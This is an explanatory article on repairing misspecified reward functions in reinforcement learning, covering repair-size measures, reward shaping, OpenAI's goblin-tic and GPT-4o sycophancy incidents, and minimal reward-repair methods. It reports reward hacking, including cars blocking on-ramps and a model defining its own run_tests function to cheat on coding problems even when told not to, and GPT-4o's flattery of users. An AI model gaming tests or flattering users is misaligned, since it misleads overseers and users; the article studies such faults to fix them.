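# Repairing misspecified AI objectives: small targeted fixes, broad corrections and overcorrection

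## What a misspecified objective is, and how the size of a repair is measured

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by using a formula to score the results of its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers choose the formula, and quite often it rewards something slightly different from what they wanted. Repairing such a misspecified objective means changing the score, or the training around it, until the system does what its designers intended. A faulty system usually does a good deal right as well, so the designers also have to decide how much to change. The size of a change can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ widely.

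### The vocabulary

At each step the environment is in some state, such as a chess position or the traffic on a motorway. The system takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. This move is called a transition, and a sequence of transitions is a trajectory. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and "behaviour" in this field nearly always means the policy. A reward function assigns a number to every state or transition, and the return is the sum of those numbers along a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

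*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies the same terms to language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further for particular tasks or styles of answering. Much fine-tuning now uses reinforcement learning, which requires a reward.

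The reward in chess is easy to write down. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), defines it as 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for everything else. In most other tasks, designers usually can't fully state or measure what they want (the true objective), so they train on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. Some proxies are formulas written by hand. Others are reward models, which learn to predict human judgement. People compare pairs of trajectories or answers and pick the better one, and the model learns scores such that the bigger the gap between two options, the more likely people are to pick the higher-scoring one.

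Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in ways that fail the true objective. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give an example in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A system that maximises average vehicle speed, a plausible proxy for good traffic flow, could have cars block the on-ramps to stop other vehicles from joining the motorway and slowing it down.

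### When a proxy counts as misspecified

Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the proxy, and $J_r(\pi)$ the expected true return of a policy π. Write $\pi^*_r$ for the policy that is best for the true reward and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for the one that is best for the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the proxy misspecified if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r).$$

In words: do as well as possible by the proxy, and you earn less of what the designers care about than you could have.

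Under this definition, a proxy can have the wrong number in every entry and still count as correctly specified, provided its best policy is also truly best. It can also be correctly specified in one environment and misspecified in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the system chooses A and the error goes unnoticed. If A becomes unreachable, the system chooses C, the outcome the user likes least. The inequality concerns the proxy's *best* policy, which a real training run may not find. A weak learner can miss an exploit that a stronger one discovers, in which case the fault in the proxy stays hidden until training improves.

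A small repair (also called a minimal repair, or a patch) is meant to correct the observed failure and leave everything else as it was, for instance by adding a learned correction to the reward for a few transitions. A broad correction is meant to change behaviour well beyond the observed failure, for instance by retraining a model on general principles. Overcorrection occurs when a repair reduces the failure but makes previously acceptable behaviour worse, as when a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests starts refusing harmless ones. Because the first two terms describe what the designers intend and overcorrection describes a result, a small repair can overcorrect and a broad one need not.

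### Three measures of size

One way to measure the size of a repair is to count how much of the specification it edits: lines of code, terms in a formula, or states or transitions with a new reward. People tend to have this measure in mind when they talk of a "quick patch". The count depends heavily on notation. For example, multiplying all rewards by 1,000 is one edit in a program but thousands of edits in a table. The count means even less for a neural-network reward model, because a short round of retraining can slightly change every parameter.

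Another is to ask how far the reward values move, for example by taking the largest change in the reward for any single transition.

The remaining measure compares the policies before and after the repair. A common choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each action's probabilities under the old and new policies. It runs from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no actions in common). Designers ultimately care about behaviour, but it is the hardest of the three to measure because the result depends on which situations they examine. In the A, B, C example, a repair that corrected the ranking would not change observable behaviour until somebody closed off A.

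The measures don't move together, since a small edit can change behavior a lot and a large edit can change it only a little.

### Large changes in reward that leave behaviour alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy. Multiplying everything by a positive number does, unsurprisingly. So does potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then, for every transition from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, add

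$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The designer can make Φ as large as they like, so long as it is finite, and the optimal policies stay exactly where they were.

This is because most of the terms cancel. Along a trajectory, the first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel. The same happens at each later step, and as Gleave and colleagues explain, only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains after T steps. With discounting, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as T grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the system started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

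Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of transformation may make a suboptimal policy look best. They traced some well-known bugs in hand-shaped rewards to bonuses that were not potential-based.

The theorem concerns optimal policies, however, and training may stop short of those. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that started with different estimates of how good each action is. So shaping can change how learning proceeds and what a partly trained system does, even though it does not change which policies are optimal.

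### Small changes in reward that overturn behaviour

For the opposite case, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built an environment with three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching a halfway state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the goal, where the reward is a large amount M, and then it returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the common state or the halfway state. A policy's score is its average reward per step.

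If M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full circuit takes about 102 steps (100 waiting in the common state, one halfway and one at the goal) and earns 100 − 1 = 99. A system that always moves therefore averages 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which a system gets by reaching the halfway state and staying there forever.

Now suppose the proxy gives the halfway state a reward of 1 instead of −1, as partial credit for progress toward the goal, and is otherwise correct. Under the proxy, a circuit earns 101 in 102 steps, just under 1 per step, while standing still halfway earns exactly 1 per step. The best policy for the proxy therefore stops at the halfway state and never reaches the goal again. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. Under a formula that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) derive in the extended version of the paper, stopping becomes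 the best policy for the proxy once the halfway reward exceeds about 0.99.

The proxy rewards a means as if it were an end. The halfway state has negligible reward, but it has high *value*, meaning that high reward tends to follow from it. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals $(1-\beta)r + \beta V$, where r is the true reward and V is the value of each state under the best policy. In the example above, β is only about 0.02. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the best policy for the proxy is the worst possible policy for the true reward when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

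Reward models can learn this confusion from sensible human choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps and judge them by where they lead, the standard learning method recovers the value function, up to a constant, which is conflation of degree 1. They point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that trained agents on learned rewards in Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

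The same environment can be used to compare the measures. The shaping row uses γ = 1, which suits an average over an endless run. Entering the halfway state then adds a million to the reward, leaving it subtracts a million, and staying there adds nothing.

| Change to the true reward (M = 100, ε = 1/100) | What it edits | Largest move in any reward | Best policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the halfway state from −1 to 0.9 | One state | 1.9 | Same as before |
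| Raise the halfway state from −1 to 1 | One state | 2 | Stays halfway for ever |
| Multiply every reward by 1,000 | Both nonzero rewards | 99,900 | Same as before |
| Add shaping with Φ = 1,000,000 halfway and 0 elsewhere | Every transition into or out of the halfway state | 1,000,000 | Same as before |

A further change of 0.1 between the first row and the second flips the policy completely. The last row shows that the credit for being halfway was flawed because the system could collect it repeatedly by standing still, whereas a shaping bonus is deducted when the system leaves the halfway point.

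The theorem covers only this three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too restrictive to hold in real settings. They still expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some high-value, low-reward state is easy to occupy. Whether a change in reward is "slight" also depends on what it is compared with. A change of 2 is small beside a goal worth 100, but it is as large as the whole range of averages that policies can achieve here, which runs only from −1 to 0.97. In general, choosing the best policy for an altered reward lowers the true average per step by at most twice the largest alteration, because the alteration can overrate the chosen policy and underrate the right one by at most that amount each. It therefore seems that designers should compare an edit with the differences in return between policies,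 not with the biggest number in the reward table.

Xu gives a more general reason to expect jumps. If no reward changes by more than δ, the expected return from acting optimally changes by at most δ/(1−γ), but the optimal policy can change abruptly. Where m actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can always make one of them the only best action. A policy that had chosen evenly among them then shifts by a total variation distance of (m−1)/m, which is at least one half. This shift makes almost no difference under the old reward, since the actions were tied, but it does harm when the old reward had left something out. For example, a reward for correct final answers may not distinguish sound reasoning from a shortcut with a made-up justification, and a tiny extra term can then decide which of the two the model produces.

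Gleave and colleagues devised a better measure of reward distance, called EPIC, which removes any potential-based shaping, ignores scale, and rates the remaining difference from 0 to 1. The last two rows of the table would score zero. They also proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true return can be lost by optimising the wrong reward. The limit can be very loose, because it is the distance multiplied by 16, by the overall magnitude of the rewards, by 1/(1−γ), and by a factor that reflects how well the comparison covers the transitions the policies actually make. With three states, two actions and uniform coverage, that last factor can be as high as 18. No reward distance can guarantee a loss. If the environment jumps to a random state whatever the system does, all policies earn the same return and even an absurd reward is harmless.

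### Too narrow, too strong, or both

A designer has to judge a repair by the behaviour it produces, both where the failure occurred and where nothing was wrong, because neither the length of an edit nor the size of the change in reward values determines what a system will do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that correcting only a few transitions may be enough to restore near-optimal behaviour, and they warn against unnecessary adjustments that degrade a correct reward signal. Marklund and colleagues worry about the opposite error. They write that a company could fix each bad habit of its AI therapist with a bespoke solution and then find the system pursuing some other intermediate goal.

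These errors can occur together. Suppose the designers of the traffic system respond to the blocked on-ramps with a heavy penalty for any car that stands still on a ramp. The policy may have cars crawl along the ramp at walking pace, which still blocks it, so the repair is too narrow. The penalty also falls on a car that stops because there is no safe gap, and the policy may push that car into traffic, so the repair is too strong. A larger penalty would make the unsafe merging worse without stopping the crawling, and a smaller one would bring back the original problem of cars stopping and blocking the ramp.

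## Finding the cause and choosing where to repair it

The penalty on stationary cars did not remove the cause of the problem, which was that the average-speed score rewarded blocking the ramps. Finding a cause like this is harder with a language model, because developers train it on several reward signals at once and may reuse its answers as training text for the next model. OpenAI has published accounts of two such searches. In April 2025, before it fully understood the fault, it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A year later it explained how it had traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to one reward signal.

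### From symptom to cause

Developers start by reproducing the failure, finding prompts that trigger it often enough to study. A language model's output is partly random, so one odd answer proves little. Developers then measure how often the failure occurs across model versions, products and settings. A failure that occurs at the same rate everywhere could come from anything the models have in common, such as training text from the web. If it occurs mostly in one setting, they can look at what is different about that setting.

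Several things may be peculiar to it, and the scores that the model's answers received in training can help to separate them. For a reward signal $r_i$ and a task $x$, let $\bar r_i^{\,+}(x)$ be the average score of answers that show the fault and $\bar r_i^{\,-}(x)$ the average score of answers that don't. The uplift is

$$u_i(x) = \bar r_i^{\,+}(x) - \bar r_i^{\,-}(x).$$

If the uplift is positive across many tasks, training on that signal probably makes the fault more common. Answers have to be compared within the same task because some tasks tend to get higher scores than others. If goblins came up mainly in answers to casual questions, which score well anyway, a comparison across all answers would make a harmless reward look faulty.

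Once the developers suspect a particular training signal, they check for the failure in places where that signal never applied. If the failure has spread there, removing the signal from future training won't fix the current model, and the training data may need repair as well.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. The company has not published the underlying rates, and a rare word could still be rare after its use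 nearly tripled.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in mentions of goblins, and this time staff sorted them by the personality that users had selected. Each personality had its own system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from an internet trend would have appeared more evenly across personalities.

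The prompt was an obvious candidate, since a model told to be nerdy and playful may well mention goblins. But mentions had also grown from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

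That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the uplift was in any of them. The comparison also shows only a correlation. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. A stricter test would replace the goblin in an answer with a neutral phrase and score the answer again, but OpenAI mentions no such test. Correcting for the word is enough if the reward responds to the word itself, but if it responds to a whole style of joke, other words from that style can take the goblin's place. OpenAI's later search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data fits the second explanation better, because it also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

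OpenAI then checked for spread. It had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it tracked mentions over the course of training with and without that prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model at large, and it described a loop that could carry it further:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
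2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a creature.
3. The model produces creatures more often.
4. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text.
5. The model that learns from those examples produces creatures more readily still.

*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, gives second-hand figures showing that goblin mentions rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but fell by 3.2% under the default one. If they are right, the spread OpenAI saw in training had not yet reached ordinary ChatGPT users in GPT-5.4. It did appear in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

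Some independent evidence suggests that training history affects how far such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, using one system prompt at a time, and then measured how often goblins appeared under other prompts. When they trained the habit only under a persona, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under that persona and 0.4% under other prompts. When they first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt, the same persona training ended with 72.8% under the persona and 68.0% under other prompts. Most of that spread came from the first round, which alone had produced 46.4% under other prompts, but the persona training then increased it.

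These experiments trained models on examples to imitate, without any reward, so they are more relevant to the loop than to the original leak. OpenAI doesn't say whether the creature-filled examples in its fine-tuning data included the Nerdy prompt. If they didn't, they could have had the same effect as that first round and spread the habit from one persona to the whole model.

### Four repairs for one habit

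OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This changed the product but not the model, so it could remove at most the two-thirds of mentions that came from Nerdy users.

For future models, OpenAI removed the reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. If it had only removed the reward signal, a new model could still have learned the habit by imitating existing examples, and if it had only filtered the data, training would have kept producing new ones. A word filter can also remove too much or too little. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out every animal would have discarded good answers, while filtering out only goblins would have missed examples with raccoons.

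Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI employees noticed the goblin references immediately when they tried the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt that Codex sends with every request. The instruction bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who wanted the references back.

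Wired reported the repair instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI explained the cause the next day, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). Some outside commentators called the fix fairly superficial and argued that the deeper problem was a reinforcement-learning process that OpenAI itself understood poorly.

This fairly describes the Codex instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* called a workaround and which OpenAI presents only as a mitigation. It seems less fair to the other changes, since removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause that the audit identified. OpenAI adds that the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, which partly answers the broader complaint. But its account contains no measurements from a model trained after the changes, so outsiders can't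 tell whether they worked. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that the account also lacks absolute rates, confidence intervals and any estimate of how much the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed. She expects a model without goblins to develop some other stylistic marker.

### The update that flattered users

In the goblin case, one reward had an unwanted side effect. The earlier incident with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, resulted from how several changes combined.

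OpenAI's engineers usually test many small adjustments to the training separately, then merge them into one updated model and evaluate it. The update of 25 April 2025 merged changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they seem to have weakened the company's primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

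A small calculation shows how changes can pass one by one and fail together. Suppose the total reward for an answer is a weighted sum of several signals,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

and under the old weights a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point. Let each of three changes move the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. After any one change the candid answer still leads by 0.6, and after any two it leads by 0.2. With all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training now favours it. The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights, but the jump is of the same kind as the one in Marklund and colleagues' three-state environment, where the last small change in a reward reversed the best policy.

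OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model and the rest kept the old one, and the users with the new model seemed to like it. But A/B tests of this kind measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. A test can expose a flaw in a proxy only if it measures something the proxy leaves out, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. The behaviour that the reward had overproduced was therefore likely to score well in the test.

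OpenAI had a test of that sort and overruled it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the version that won the A/B tests, known internally as HH, also brought users back more often. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI has confirmed that some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and that the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. It now calls this the wrong decision.

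The designers had written down what they wanted. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointing out that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. But no launch test checked for sycophancy, and the reward no longer discouraged it strongly enough.

### Why OpenAI rolled back

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and watched early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

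OpenAI doesn't say why it went beyond the prompt change, but its reasons are easy to infer. The new prompt didn't change the trained model, and OpenAI expected it to remove only part of the harm. Fixing the rewards would have required a diagnosis and further training, and OpenAI had neither ready. It could restore an earlier model immediately, without knowing which change had caused the harm.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out as the rollback finished and attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Three days later, in a fuller account that it called an "early assessment", the company said that several changes together had weakened the primary reward signal. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, found the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Employees who spoke to Hill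 and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. These explanations overlap, but they point to different repairs. If the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal caused the problem, OpenAI should give it less weight. If the primary signal had lost influence, restoring its share might be enough, and the thumbs signal could stay.

The rollback did not restore a sound model either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored, a March update known as GG, was also sycophantic, although OpenAI said its responses were more balanced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest. OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

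That disagreement is a reason for caution about both cases, since the main account of each comes from the company whose system failed. For GPT-4o, reporters could compare OpenAI's version with what its employees remembered. Nobody outside the company has checked the goblin figures against its training records. Zhao and colleagues show that a goblin habit can spread in a similar way, which makes OpenAI's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that since September 2026 OpenAI has been publishing accounts of misbehaviour before it has fully explained or fixed it, though the company still writes them.

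### Five places to make a repair

Between them, the two incidents involved repairs to instructions, rewards, training data and the choice of model. Developers can also repair the training environment or its grader, the program that checks the model's answers and awards the reward.

| Place of repair | Speed | How to undo it | Reach | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Hours | Delete the text | Only products that carry it | The trained habit |
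| Reward | Needs new training | Restore the signal and train again | Models trained afterwards | Current models, and examples already in the data |
| Training data | Needs new training | Restore the examples and train again | Models trained on the new data | The reward that produced the examples, and variants the filter misses |
| Environment or grader | A quick edit, then new training | Reverse the edit and train again | Models trained in that environment | Current models, and other loopholes |
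| Earlier model | About a day for GPT-4o | Release the newer model again | All behaviour, good and bad | The training process, and faults the earlier model shares |

An instruction is the natural first response because it is fast and easy to withdraw, but it may not override what the model has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained a model until it accepted all harmful requests. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. In their coding experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning cheated on 49.8% of problems, and on 53.6% when told to solve them normally and not to cheat. Both tests used a small model, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. An instruction can also forbid more than the fault requires. OpenAI had identified about six creatures as tics, but the ban in Codex covers all animals except where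 they are relevant.

Going back to an earlier model is almost as quick, if a good one exists. The goblin habit was measurable in GPT-5.1 and may have started earlier, so OpenAI would have had to give up several generations of improvements to remove a figure of speech this way. Even for GPT-4o, the rollback discarded whatever the update had done well, including any benefit from the fresher data.

The coding experiment is the clearest case for repairing a grader. The problem statement told the model that a function called run_tests would evaluate its solution. The model could define that function itself, and the grader gave full marks as long as the function ran without an error, so an empty test scored as well as a correct program. Before training, the model never used this loophole. The loophole is clearly the cause, and the repair is clearly to have the grader ignore the model's function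 and run the real tests. Correct solutions would still get full marks. Few graders fail so visibly, however. Zhao and colleagues note that exploits can emerge during training and be hard to detect, in which case nobody knows which line to edit.

The researchers tried an alternative that doesn't require finding the cause. They left the loophole open and penalised the model during training whenever its behaviour without a system prompt drifted from the original model's. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under each of the four prompts in the main comparison. With the prompt used in training, the model solved 44.2% of problems, close to the 45.4% it reached after ordinary reinforcement learning and well above the 38.0% it started with. The result is encouraging for developers who can't find a cause, although it comes from one small model and one loophole. The grader still rewards cheating, and with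 the weakest penalty the researchers tried, a prompt that described the loophole led the model to cheat on 7.6% of problems.

Changing the reward addresses an earlier cause than adding an instruction does, but the designers have to decide how much of the signal to give up. OpenAI could delete the entire Nerdy reward because it had retired the personality that the reward served. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data are harder to give up because, according to OpenAI, they are often useful, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI responded to the incident by revising how it collects and weighs feedback, with more emphasis on long-term satisfaction. When a reward scores most answers correctly, the repair should change only how it scores the others.

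## Designing the smallest change to a reward that corrects behaviour

Designers who have traced a failure to the reward can either correct the part that failed or learn a new reward from people's judgements. Most of the old reward is usually right, and keeping it tends to take less work. The advantage of starting again is that nobody has to work out exactly what was wrong.

### The case for keeping most of the old reward

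Designers can use what they know about a task to write a reward by hand. In robotics, they might penalise the distance between the gripper and the object it should pick up. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Residual Reward Models* that a robot with such a reward moves in roughly the right direction from the start. This also helps the people who judge its attempts, because two partly successful reaches are easier to compare than two random movements.

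If only a few transitions have the wrong reward, the correction may be much simpler than the full reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect that people would then need to make fewer comparisons to teach it. It is less clear how often the errors are limited to a few transitions. Some are, such as a bug that a system exploits in one part of its environment, but a reward that omits a consideration is wrong wherever that consideration matters. One of their test cases is a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward ignores the political cost of lockdowns, so it is wrong at every step with a lockdown in force. The correction may still be simple, since it adds one missing term, but it applies to more than a few transitions.

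A correction is easier to trace and undo if designers store it separately from the old reward. They can compute it for any transition, see where it is large, and switch it off to get the old reward back exactly, though any system already trained on the corrected reward will need retraining. If they retrain the whole reward model instead, every score might change slightly, and it would be hard to tell which changes fixed the fault.

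Designers now mostly make such repairs by hand. They write a reward, train a system, watch what it does, edit the reward and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this works eventually but is slow and requires expertise that a public health official, for example, doesn't have. Automating the process requires an exact definition of the smallest adequate change.

### The minimum-change problem

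Let $R$ be the old reward, $R'$ the new one and $\pi^\dagger$ the policy that the designers want. The problem is to find

$$\min_{R'} \|R' - R\| \quad \text{such that} \quad J_{R'}(\pi^\dagger) \ge J_{R'}(\pi) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other policy } \pi.$$

The new reward should be as close as possible to the old one while making the wanted policy, $\pi^\dagger$, beat every other deterministic policy by a margin ε. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the condition also covered policies that randomize, no reward could satisfy it, because a policy that follows $\pi^\dagger$ but randomly deviates once in a million steps earns almost exactly as much.

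The margin prevents ties, which a system might break the wrong way, and ensures that a smallest change exists. To get the system moving again in Marklund and colleagues' three-state environment, a repair has to lower the proxy reward for being halfway to below 100/101, or about 0.990099. A reward of 0.9900 works, but 0.99009 also works and is closer to the original, and for any value that works there is another that is closer still. If the right policy must win by at least 0.1 per step, the smallest change lowers the reward to about 0.89.

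The true reward for being halfway is −1, so this repair corrects the behaviour but leaves the halfway reward almost as wrong as before. The problem requires nothing more, which makes the solution fragile. If leaving the common state becomes twice as hard, a full circuit takes about 202 steps instead of 102. The circuit then averages about 0.5 per step under the repaired proxy, while standing still halfway earns 0.89, so the system stops there again. Under the true reward, completing the circuit would still be best. A larger margin gives some protection against such changes but requires a larger edit.

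### A race with two loops

In a hypothetical race lasting 20 steps, a car earns 1 point each time it touches a checkpoint and 10 points for finishing. The designers want it to finish. The car has four options. It can take the intended route, where it touches 3 checkpoints and finishes, earning 13 points. It can follow loop A, where it touches checkpoints 20 times without finishing, or loop B, where it does so 18 times. It can also stand still. The routes share no checkpoints.

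| Reward | Honest route | Loop A | Loop B | Standing still | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 20 | 18 | 0 | Loop A |
| Loop A's checkpoints pay nothing | 13 | 0 | 18 | 0 | Loop B |
| Every checkpoint pays 0.5 | 11.5 | 10 | 9 | 0 | Honest route |
| Every checkpoint costs 5 | −5 | −100 | −90 | 0 | Standing still |

The obvious fix, removing the reward for loop A's checkpoints, fails because the intended route must score higher than every alternative, including any that nobody has seen the car use. Deducting 5 per checkpoint makes both loops unattractive, but it does the same to the intended route.

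If each checkpoint is worth $p$ points, the honest route earns $10 + 3p$ and loop A earns $20p$. The honest route beats loop A when $p$ is below 10/17, about 0.59, and beats standing still when $p$ is above −10/3. Any value between these bounds works, and those closest to the original value of 1 are at the upper end. If the honest route must beat loop A by at least 1.5 points, the closest value is exactly 0.5.

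Designers could get the same margin by raising the prize for finishing from 10 to 18.5, which edits a single number but moves it by 8.5. They could also change every payment separately, moving none by more than about 0.35. The loops' checkpoints would drop to 0.65, the honest route's would rise to 1.35, and finishing would pay 10.35. This is the smallest repair when measured by the largest change to any one payment, but designers have to know which checkpoints belong to which loop. They can make the uniform cut without knowing this. If a car can touch at most one checkpoint per step, no loop can earn more than 10 points in 20 steps at the lower rate, so the cut also deals with loops that nobody has found. The smallest repair can therefore be a worse choice than a slightly larger one that relies on less information.

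### Solving it for larger systems

The idea of a minimal repair comes from formal verification, in which engineers check a mathematical model of a system against a stated requirement. When the model fails, they can use model repair to search for a changed version that passes. *Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) requires the changes to be as small as possible, measured by a distance it defines between models. *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) traces the probabilistic version to a 2011 paper by Smolka and colleagues, in which the repair adjusts a system's probabilities of moving between states until, for example, its chance of reaching a bad state is at most 1 in 1,000.

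That suits a machine whose parts an engineer can make more reliable, but a designer of self-driving cars can't change how the motorway works. In 2018 Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, in *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, applied the same idea to rewards. For a car that has to overtake a van, they learned a reward from an expert's driving. It was a weighted sum of three features of each position: the lane, the distance from the nearest unsafe position, and whether the manoeuvre was complete. Under the best policy for that reward, a car directly behind the van would drive into it. They looked for the smallest change to the weights that would make changing lanes in that position worth more than driving on. Raising the distance weight from 0.29 to 0.39 was enough.

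The requirement covered one position, but the weight applies to all of them, and the repaired policy also differs from the old one in a second position, where the car returns to the right-hand lane a step sooner after passing the van. The expert had done the same, so this side effect was welcome, but the stated problem did not guarantee that it would be.

Ghosh and colleagues' environment had only eleven positions, so they could check the whole policy by eye. But an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, and the wanted one must earn more reward than all the others. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, showed how to avoid comparing them one by one. They were studying how to influence people. For example, a teacher might offer rewards to get a student to adopt particular study habits, without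 punishing the student or exceeding a budget. Their method relies on the fact that if taking one different action and then returning to the wanted policy never increases the total reward, no combination of such deviations does either. With 20 states and 5 actions, that leaves 80 deviations to check.

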